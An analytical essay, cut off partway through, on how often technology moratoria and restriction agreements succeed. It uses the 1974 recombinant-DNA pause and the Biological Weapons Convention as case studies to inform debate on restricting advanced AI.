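# Base rates for the success of technology moratoria and restriction agreements

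## What is being estimated, and why it matters

Governments, and sometimes scientists acting on their own, have often tried to restrict technologies they judged too dangerous by banning weapons, phasing out chemicals, pausing lines of research and limiting what states may test. Some of these efforts worked as intended. Others never came into force, or stayed in force while some parties broke them. People who want to pause or limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to cite the successes, and their opponents the failures. A base rate is a more systematic way to use this history. It is the share of comparable past cases in which a given outcome occurred, so the base rate for technology restrictions is roughly how often they have worked.

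Here, a restriction is any moratorium, ban, phase-out or limit on developing, making, testing or using a technology. A moratorium is a pause intended to be temporary, whether it is legally binding or only a request to colleagues.

### The decision

The base rate matters because restrictions are costly. A limit on AI would mean giving up, or at least postponing, whatever medicines, products and growth the restricted systems would have brought, and somebody would have to pay for enforcement. On expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, a restriction is worth imposing if

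p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the restriction. Efficacy, e, is the expected share of the targeted risk that the restriction removes, compared with what would have happened without it. Counterterrorism analysts use the same product. An article on the press-criticism site Nieman Watchdog gives the benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack, times the losses, times the reduction in risk.

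Most of the argument about AI concerns p and L. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The loss is large on almost any accounting. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so Jones calculates that each person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per head, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. This calculation doesn't depend on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on catastrophic risk.

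The cost of a restriction should be measured against the same counterfactual as its benefit. In its guidelines for economists, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline as a future without the rule, which may look quite different from the present. If an industry is already shrinking, a rule against it will cost less and do less good than today's figures suggest.

### How efficacy goes missing

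Efficacy gets much less attention than the other terms. Analysts often treat the difference between a world with the dangerous technology and a world without it as the value of a ban, which amounts to setting e to one.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner who can either develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, or give it up. If the planner gives it up, the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no threat to human survival. On their baseline assumptions, the planner should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. But a real government cannot guarantee that transformative AI is never developed. It can only impose a restriction, which others may evade or outlast, and then some of the risk remains even though much of the growth is lost.

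Something similar happens when they price safety measures in a world where nobody can halt AI. For a planner who is less averse to risk, they find that avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year. They conclude from figures like this that the world vastly underinvests in AI safety. But that price is for removing the whole 10 percent. If the money only cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, the acceptable price under their other assumptions would be about a fifth of consumption. That is a drop of more than two-thirds of consumption, though the sum is still enormous and the conclusion about underinvestment may well survive.

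Jones includes efficacy in the calculation. In his baseline case, the extinction risk is 1 percent, no amount of spending can remove half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output each year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent, so e in the notation above is about 0.33. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best amount falls to 5.9 percent of output and e to 0.07. If only a tenth is removable, the best amount is zero, even though the initial risk is still 1 percent. When Jones drew his parameters at random from wide ranges 10 million times, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was zero in a third of the draws.

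*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, by Mueller and Stewart, argues that it is impossible to judge whether a measure justifies its cost without some figure for the expected reduction in risk. Yet when they searched the reports of the US Department of Homeland Security for *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they found only one published reference to a numerical estimate of risk reduction. The department frequently rated targets by adding a score of up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection. Multiplying the scores would prevent this, because a zero for likelihood would make the product zero.

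EPA economists commonly make a milder form of this assumption. They assume full compliance with rules already in force, even where firms are breaking them, and add a partial-compliance baseline when the difference could change the result. This convention is probably tolerable for existing domestic rules, but applying it to a treaty among rival states would mean assuming most of what needs to be estimated.

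Opponents of restrictions can make the reverse mistake. Anyone who says that bans never work is setting e to zero, which is also a claim about the historical record.

### Reference classes, priors and the five cases

To get a base rate, a forecaster must first pick a reference class, the set of past cases considered comparable to the new one. The rate in that class can serve as a prior, the forecaster's probability before considering the particulars of the new case. If 6 of 20 comparable restrictions achieved their aims (an invented figure), the base rate is 30 percent, and the forecaster could reasonably start there and adjust up or down for the particulars of AI. A different reference class can give a very different rate, a problem covered in the later discussion of how to turn the record into a probability.

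Five cases get detailed treatment:

- In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections.
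- Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
- A 1963 treaty bars its parties from nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a 1996 treaty that has never entered into force would bar all nuclear explosions.
- After the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed the cloning of human beings.

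All five are famous, and proposals that went nowhere seldom become famous. Relying on these five may therefore introduce a selection effect, a bias that arises when the cases we can observe are not typical of all cases.

### Four meanings of success

"It worked" can mean at least four things. Each historical case therefore gets a score on the same four questions:

1. Adoption: did the proposed restriction come into effect among the actors who mattered?
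2. Compliance: did those whom it bound keep to its terms?
3. Changed behavior: did people or states act differently from how they would have acted without it?
4. Aim achieved: did the makers of the restriction prevent the harm, or get the outcome, that they named at the time?

The political scientist Oran Young makes similar distinctions in his review of environmental agreements, *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011). He separates the outputs of a regime (the field's word for an agreement together with the rules and institutions around it) from changes in behavior and from progress on the underlying problem. Outputs are the regulations and machinery that put the agreement into practice. Success with outputs or behavior does not guarantee progress on the problem. In one data set he cites, 50 percent of regimes changed behavior, while 35 percent played a significant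 role in solving the problem.

Counting compliance can give a very different result from estimating an agreement's effect, as European sulfur emissions show. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, governments promised to cut sulfur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. Bulgaria signed and kept its promise with a cut of 31 percent. But in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helm and Sprinz (2000) collected expert estimates of what each country would have done if Europe had had no air-pollution regime, and the estimate for Bulgaria was a cut of 30 percent. Britain did not join the protocol. Its estimated cut without the regime was 29 percent, and its actual cut was 35 percent. A count of compliance would list Bulgaria as a success and omit Britain, where the regime seems to have had a larger effect.

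By the same estimates, European countries together would have cut sulfur emissions by 41 percent with no regime, well above the 30 percent the protocol required. Governments tend to promise what they already expect to do, so high compliance is weak evidence that a restriction had any effect.

A restriction's aim can also be met without the restriction deserving credit, if the feared harm was never going to happen. An assessment therefore has to consider behavior as well as the aim, and a quoted success rate means little until the reader knows which of the four questions it answers.

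### A measure from environmental treaties

Researchers on environmental treaties have tried to put changed behavior and problem-solving on a single scale. Helm and Sprinz define the effectiveness of a regime as

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance. NR is the no-regime counterfactual, the performance that would have occurred without the agreement. CO is the collective optimum, the performance that a perfect agreement would have produced. The denominator is the total improvement possible, and E is the fraction of it that the parties achieved. A score of 0 means that the agreement made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the parties reached the collective optimum.

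In a hypothetical example, a group of countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant without an agreement and emits 40 with one. The best level for the group as a whole, weighing the damage against the cost of cutting, is 10. Then E = (40 − 100) / (10 − 100) = −60 / −90 = 0.67, so the countries achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement.

Only AP, of the three inputs, can be measured directly, and the real scores depend heavily on how researchers estimate the other two. For sulfur, Helm and Sprinz had teams in ten countries interview at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and academia. The teams asked how much the country's government would have cut emissions on its own. Where the answers differed from those of a long-standing specialist on the regime, Helm and Sprinz took the average. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's answers.

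Helm and Sprinz then used game theory to derive the optimum from the counterfactual. A government acting alone will cut emissions until the cost of cutting one more ton equals the damage that ton would do at home. They could therefore infer how much each government minds pollution from its behavior without a regime. In the collective optimum, each government also counts the damage its emissions do abroad, so most governments cut more. Solving for all the countries at once, they found that the optimal cut in sulfur was 62 percent, compared with 41 percent without the regime and an actual cut of 49 percent. They scored the sulfur regime at 0.39 and the nitrogen oxides regime at 0.31.

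These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage rises with the square of the excess pollution. If damage rises linearly instead, the optimal sulfur cut becomes 76 percent, the sulfur score drops to 0.24, and the nitrogen oxides score drops to 0.11. Errors in the counterfactual matter just as much. With the sulfur optimum held at 62 percent, a counterfactual of 35 percent would give a score of 0.52, and one of 45 percent would give 0.24. In practice the optimum would change too, because Helm and Sprinz computed it from the counterfactual.

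Young has been the measure's main critic, beginning with *Inferences and Indices* (2001). His central objection is that researchers cannot reliably estimate NR or CO. The game can have several equilibria, so theory may not identify a single counterfactual. He also thought that modeling states without a treaty as wholly uncoordinated assumes the worst case, which inflates the treaty's credit. He called the optimum "an essentially contested concept," since an economist weighing costs against benefits and an ecologist looking for a safe threshold will put it in different places. And because the score omits side effects, a regime that did more harm than good could score well.

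Two of the measure's developers and a colleague replied in Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. They conceded a good deal, including the point about multiple equilibria. But their experts knew how much cooperation existed before the regime, so in practice the estimates did not assume there was none. Researchers can also publish a sensitivity figure beside each score; in the sulfur case, a change of one percentage point in actual performance changes the score by 0.05. The three argued that any causal claim about a treaty requires some counterfactual, and that critics had not produced a better method. Finally, a comparison between two regimes can be right even when both scores are wrong, if the errors are about the same size from case to case.

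In *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young agreed that the measure was conceptually appealing but argued that the revised version left fundamental problems with the no-regime counterfactual (NR) and the collective optimum (CO) unsolved. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that they considered the measure imperfect, whereas Young considered it fundamentally flawed. They added that most of the alternatives can show whether a regime made a difference but not whether it solved the problem. In his own 2011 review, Young presented the measure as conceptually attractive but hard to put into practice.

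The defense based on comparisons works for scholars who want to know why some treaties do better than others, because an error shared by two scores doesn't change their ranking. It is less useful to forecasters, who need the level itself to estimate how much risk a new restriction would remove, and the shared error would distort that estimate. The four-question score is cruder than E but safer for this purpose, because judging whether behavior changed at all requires only a rough view of the counterfactual and no view of the optimum.

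### Why a probability of success is not an efficacy

Neither E nor a success rate can replace e in the inequality. E measures improvement as a share of the best attainable improvement, while e measures it as a share of the total risk. In the invented pollution example, if harm is proportional to emissions, the agreement removed 60 of 100 units of harm, so e is 0.60 where E is 0.67. The gap is much wider when much of the risk cannot be removed. In Jones's baseline case, society removes 67 percent of the risk that spending could remove, but only 33 percent of the total.

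A probability of success is the chance that an outcome meets some threshold. It doesn't measure how far the outcome exceeds the threshold, or what happens if it falls short. For example, a strict treaty might have a 50 percent chance of success, where success removes 80 percent of the risk and failure still removes 10 percent by slowing a few developers. Its efficacy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A modest reporting rule might have a 90 percent chance of success, where success removes 20 percent of the risk and failure removes none. Its efficacy is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Before costs, the treaty is worth more than twice as much as the rule, even though it is much less likely to succeed. A success rate equals efficacy only if success removes all of the risk and failure removes none, or if deviations from these two conditions happen to cancel.

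The average must also give more weight to situations in which the risk is high. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to be cheap or expensive to build. If it is cheap, the risk is 18 percent, and a restriction removes only a tenth of it because so many people can evade the rules. If it is expensive, the risk is 2 percent, and the restriction removes nine-tenths of it. Multiplying the average risk, 10 percent, by the plain average of the two shares, one half, gives a benefit of 5 percentage points. The actual benefit is 1.8 points in both situations, so e is 1.8 divided by 10, or 0.18. Restrictions may well be least effective when the risk is highest, and a historical average would not show this.

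Failures also differ in the burden they impose. A proposal that nobody adopts removes no risk, but it imposes little burden beyond the effort of campaigning for it. A restriction that careful developers obey and reckless ones ignore imposes nearly the full burden. It may even increase the danger by giving reckless developers the lead, in which case e is negative. A legislator deciding whether to impose a restriction therefore needs the success rate among restrictions in force rather than among all proposals, while a campaigner deciding whether to start needs to know how often proposals are adopted.

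A moratorium that postpones a danger by a year does little to reduce it unless people use the year to learn whether the danger is real or to make the work safer. The molecular biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 asked that it last until scientists understood the hazards better or had a way to contain them.

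## The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974, a voluntary pause by scientists

The recombinant-DNA moratorium began in July 1974, when eleven American scientists requested it. Seven months later, participants at an international conference agreed that most of the work could resume. No law ever backed the request, and the scientists who made it worked in the field they were restricting.

### From one laboratory to a worldwide request

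The events that led to the moratorium began in 1971, when Stanford biochemist Paul Berg's group was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumors in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the viral genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course that June, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Pollack feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread through the human population. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he had suspended this line of work by the winter, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

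The technique soon became easy, so one laboratory's restraint mattered less. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had spliced genes and copied them in bacteria. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on July 26, 1974. The paper, usually called the Berg letter, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses. The letter asked scientists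 only to think carefully about a third type, which would put animal DNA into bacteria.

Research outside the pause could continue. The committee kept the list short partly to make others more likely to accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

The Berg letter also proposed steps that could end the pause by producing either better knowledge of the hazards or a way to contain them. The signers asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile experiments.

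### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. The organizers expected no consensus and hoped to avoid a vote. On the last evening, Grace reports, a law professor frightened the audience with a talk on who would be liable if the research hurt anyone. The next day the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly backed the organizers' proposals. Cohen and two Nobel laureates, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, voted against them, though Cohen and Watson had signed the Berg letter.

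The agreement replaced the pause with graded precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each with a level of containment. It still ruled out a few experiments with existing facilities, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Protection was to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. Scientists were to use the statement as a guide until national authorities had written their own codes.

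NIH issued its guidelines sixteen months later. At first they bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. Canada and several western European countries also agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH then relaxed the guidelines over a long period, a process that Johnson (1982) traced for Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

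| Date | Step | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| July 26, 1974 | Berg letter asks for the pause | – |
| February 27, 1975 | Asilomar agrees that most work can resume | 7 months |
| June 23, 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | 1 year 11 months |
| December 22, 1978 | First major revision takes effect, with a procedure for further changes | 4 years 5 months |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used | 5 years 6 months |
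| July 1, 1981 | NIH exempts research with that strain | 6 years 11 months |

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the letter and helped organize Asilomar, proposed with a colleague that the guidelines become a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a more limited revision that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

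Congress passed none of the bills to regulate the research, of which the National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve between 1976 and 1979. Johnson notes that proposals went as far as a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. A base rate for adoption therefore depends heavily on whether it includes these forgotten bills as failures, along with the famous success of the voluntary pause.

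### Why the pause held

By every account, scientists kept to the moratorium. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that it was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation, and Grace reaches the same conclusion. This evidence is good but not independent. Berg and Maxine Singer organized Asilomar, and Grace's four interviewees included Berg and Baltimore, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The letter set up no means of verification, so a quiet breach could have escaped notice. Still, the field was small enough that gossip could have exposed some breaches, and no historian seems to have found one.

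The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the scientists reached a voluntary consensus more easily because their field was small, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make one harder to reach now. The signers were also the field's leaders, so a young researcher who defied them would have risked a good deal.

Public funding better explains why scientists followed the later NIH guidelines than why they paused their work in 1974. Basic research in molecular biology depended on public funds, and NIH could cut off anyone who broke its guidelines. But those guidelines came two years after the letter, and nobody enforced the moratorium itself. Researchers may well have guessed, though, that carrying on would put their grants at risk.

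The terms were easy to accept because scientists gave up two types of experiment, could do other work in the meantime, and expected a meeting to reconsider the pause. Many also feared that Congress would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. They never had to maintain the pause for years, or after a conference had found the work too dangerous to resume.

Some scientists lost a lot by holding back. After Berg's group stopped its virus work in 1971, his student John Morrow joined Boyer and Cohen in copying frog genes in bacteria, which raised fewer safety concerns. By Yi's account, this took priority in gene cloning away from Berg's group, and Berg was upset. Mertz gave up the chance to be first. Fewer people might have made that choice if more money had been at stake.

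### What it left out

Efforts to commercialize recombinant DNA began during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months into the pause, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. The filing did not violate the pause, but Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the safety talks. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines.

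The guidelines did not formally bind private companies, but most complied. Johnson and Grace describe this compliance as voluntary, and Grace attributes it to social pressure and strong incentives. The National Library of Medicine instead says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then involved to comply.

The best-documented breach occurred in early 1977, during a commercial race, when a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, tried to clone the rat insulin gene using genetic material that NIH had not yet certified. Yi relates that the scientists discovered the breach on February 4 and kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. Rumors exposed the breach. Genentech lawfully avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines treated more leniently than natural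 human DNA. One of the scientists later said the controversy had influenced the change of plan, so the rules affected how researchers worked even where they didn't prevent them from reaching their goal.

Baltimore opened Asilomar by ruling out discussion of military uses and of the genetic engineering of human beings. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had spoken about the social effects of the technology, but did not. Berg and Singer defend the omission as a deliberate choice, made because time was short and the applications seemed too speculative. Critics have called the conference technocratic ever since.

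The narrow agenda limited what the agreement covered, but it probably also made agreement possible. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that success had depended on sticking to scientific questions. A similar attempt for stem-cell research apparently failed because the disagreement was about ethics. In June 1982, the NIH committee voted against adding a prohibition on weapons to the guidelines, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such weapons.

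### Did the pause prevent harm?

The accidents that worried the signers never happened. Berg and Singer report that millions of experiments over twenty years had produced no documented hazard to public health. They concede that the scientists who had seen no risk at all turned out to be right. Grace describes the dangers as "close to non-existent."

Later history suggests that the precautions were not what kept people safe. NIH loosened its rules repeatedly from 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant-DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of high-school courses, yet the feared accidents still did not happen. The weakened bacteria that scientists relied on as a biological barrier also proved hardier than they had believed. If the hazard had been large, some sign of it should have appeared as the precautions were relaxed.

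Because the hazard was close to zero, the clean record is almost no evidence of whether the moratorium worked. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer in 1974 thought it equally likely that the pause and the rules that followed would remove all of the risk or none of it. If there was no hazard, a clean record was certain either way, and the observer should stay at 50 percent. Suppose instead that unrestricted work had an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. A clean record would then be certain if the restrictions worked and have only a 20 percent chance if they didn't, so the observer should move to 83 percent confidence that they worked.

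Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but she cannot say how much. She shows why the answer depends on the type of harm. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures remove half of the harm. But if the first escape would destroy civilization, they delay that by only about a month, so their efficacy is close to zero.

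It is also unclear whether the scientists would have kept the field closed if the danger had looked worse. Grace notes that they wanted to continue their own experiments and avoid outside control, and that a sizable minority believed nobody should ever constrain science. Pollack, who raised the first alarm, told an interviewer that he would probably have rationalized his concerns away if his own work had been at stake.

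The pause did little to settle how dangerous the work was. Berg and Singer admit that participants at Asilomar still had few data, and NIH's proposed plan for a risk-assessment program is dated April 1979. Most of the reassurance came from doing experiments under containment. The seven months did give scientists time to design that containment and agree on it, which was one of the two ways the letter had offered to end the pause.

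The decision could still have been reasonable, because a small chance of a large disaster can justify a delay that does little harm. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1974 should have known better. Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do" (*An Absolute Good?*, Distillations). Asilomar also had the side benefit of improving laboratory safety at a time when newcomers were handling microbes with little training.

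The fiftieth-anniversary reassessments mostly praise or criticize the episode for reasons other than accident prevention. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a "remarkable success story" while judging the original fears "greatly overstated." By success they mean that the field proceeded cautiously, adjusted its rules and went on to produce insulin and vaccines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, similarly finds that local rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate. Yi is more skeptical and sees little evidence in the insulin race that anyone effectively controlled the technology. These judgments are compatible, and none of them supports citing Asilomar as a disaster averted.

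### Later pauses in biology

Biologists and governments have since tried pauses where the danger is better established or the potential harm is greater. Several concern gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some bird flu studies. It lasted about a year while governments and funders worked out conditions for resuming.

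The US government imposed the next pause on October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked researchers who already had money to pause voluntarily. The pause interrupted 21 projects, and NIH made exceptions for 10 of them. NIH lifted it on December 19, 2017, once the government had a process for reviewing such proposals. Like the 1974 pause, it ended with a procedure, but it lasted 38 months, more than five times as long. The dispute about whether the research was worth its risks continued.

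On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a broader suspension. His executive order covered federally funded work on any infectious agent or toxin that could produce certain dangerous results, rather than only three named viruses. The suspension was to last at least until the White House science office issued a new policy, which it had 120 days to do. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the September deadline passed without the policy. The organizers of Asilomar, by contrast, had held their meeting on time. A pause that depends on an unfinished document can run well past its intended term, and this may reasonably make researchers warier of agreeing to another.

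The call not to create mirror life resembles the Berg letter more closely. Mirror organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life, and they might escape the defenses of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to support attempts to do so. Some of the signers had been working toward such cells and gave up that goal. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025, partly to discuss which earlier steps should also be off limits.

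The 2024 signers asked for restraint with no end date on a capability they thought was at least a decade away. By that estimate, late 2026 is much too early to count the call as a success, because abstaining requires little sacrifice while nobody has the capability. The call will be tested if a laboratory gets close to developing it.

### The score for 1974

1. Adoption: yes. The leading laboratories accepted the pause within months, and NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for funding. The stricter bills in Congress failed.
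2. Compliance: yes for the moratorium, though mainly on the word of participants, and mostly for the guidelines, with the San Francisco breach as the clearest exception.
3. Changed behavior: yes, for a short time. Before the letter, some scientists who asked for the necessary materials were planning the very type of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. Without the letter, some of them would probably have gone ahead.
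4. Aim achieved: the signers got the review and the guidelines they asked for, and the feared harm did not occur. The pause deserves little or no credit for the absence of harm, because the hazard was so small. On the prevention of harm, the fair entry is "untested," and a forecaster should leave the case out of any success rate that is meant to measure it.

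## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a harder test than the recombinant-DNA pause, because the danger was real. Governments had spent decades developing weapons that spread disease before they agreed to give them up. Almost every country has since joined the convention, which has no end date and no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that hold its official papers), ran the largest biological weapons program in history while the convention was in force.

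### The American renunciation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited using biological weapons in war. It did not stop anyone from making them, and many governments joined on the understanding that they could retaliate in kind. By 1969 the United States had run an offensive program for about 25 years.

On November 25 of that year, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He did not ask Moscow for anything in return. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

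Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the US nuclear arsenal already deterred the attacks that such weapons might have deterred. But some advisers also worried that weapons this cheap would let small states threaten large ones. That was a reason to ban weapons that were useful, at least to other states, and it complicates the common claim that the United States only gave up a weapon it had no use for.

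Britain had abandoned its offensive work in the 1950s and drafted a treaty, which Nixon endorsed in the same announcement. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together but dropped that demand in March 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The US State Department (2025) counted 186 parties at the end of 2024.

### What the convention prohibits and permits

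Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes." It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Article II requires parties to destroy whatever they already have or convert it to peaceful use. They also may not help anyone else get such weapons.

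The ban therefore depends on purpose. The same microbe is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, and research intended for defense is allowed. Because Article I lists no forbidden organisms, it has not gone out of date as biology has changed. But finding a microbe in a laboratory proves little. Fifty years on, the State Department still struggles to tell some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from prohibited work.

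In Article X, the parties promise to cooperate in peaceful biology. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), each party decides for itself what this promise requires, since no later agreement defines it. Many developing countries regard this cooperation as what they get in return for joining, and object when exporters refuse to sell them equipment.

The scientists behind the 1974 pause said what would allow it to end, but the convention has no such condition. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the convention alongside other arms and environmental treaties and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. A party can leave the convention on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

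### Why there are no inspectors

Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspectors on their territory. Western governments doubted that inspection would work, since a state could hide a weapons program in a small building with an innocent use. They had also decided that they didn't need these weapons, so they thought they had little to lose if someone else cheated. Britain's early draft had provided for UN investigations of alleged use, but the negotiators dropped this provision.

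Without inspections, the convention relies on a duty to consult and a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Nobody made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia asked for an inquiry into American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

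Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged information about their laboratories once a year, under a commitment that is political rather than legal. By the State Department's count, a little over 110 parties, about 60 percent of the membership, sent a report in 2024. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the reports are true.

After the discoveries in the Soviet Union and Iraq described below, governments tried to fix the convention's lack of inspection. From 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol under which parties would declare relevant facilities, receive visits and accept investigations when another party suspected a breach. A new international organization would have run the system.

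In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said it would not support the text even with amendments. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, while visits could expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that chemical companies were already subject to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and that the protocol would make cheating riskier and more expensive even if some cheats escaped detection. The talks stopped, and no government has managed to restart them.

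### The Soviet program

Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s. In the early 1970s, as the convention was coming into being, Soviet leaders ordered a large expansion. They created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and ran it alongside the military's own laboratories. The government therefore planned to break the treaty at about the time it signed, rather than just being slow to close an old program.

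Estimates of the Soviet program's workforce at its peak in the 1980s reach about 60,000. That figure includes people who did ordinary civilian work or did not know their institute's purpose, and it relies on testimony from defectors. Even much lower figures would make the program far larger than any other known. It was still growing in June 1982, when the NIH committee left the issue of biological weapons to the convention.

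In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States concluded that the outbreak had started at a Soviet biological weapons facility and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts. No outsider had the right to inspect the site. Some well-qualified Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an influential advocate of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

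Meselson later led a team that investigated in the city. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, which settled the matter after fifteen years.

Defectors, not the treaty's provisions, exposed the wider program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments began privately pressing Mikhail Gorbachev about the program the next year. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed its existence in April 1992, seventeen years after the convention entered into force, and ordered an end to it. In May he told a newspaper that the military had been responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit one another's sites, but the visits gradually stopped within a few years and never included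 the main Russian military laboratories.

### Iraq, and what inspectors can find

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire terms required it to. It revived its biological weapons program in the mid-1980s, and from about December 1990, just before the war, it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. As a signatory, Iraq had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it was not yet bound by all the terms. A strict count of compliance would therefore leave out Iraq's program, one of the two best-documented of the period. South Africa, a party since 1975, also ran a secret program in the 1980s.

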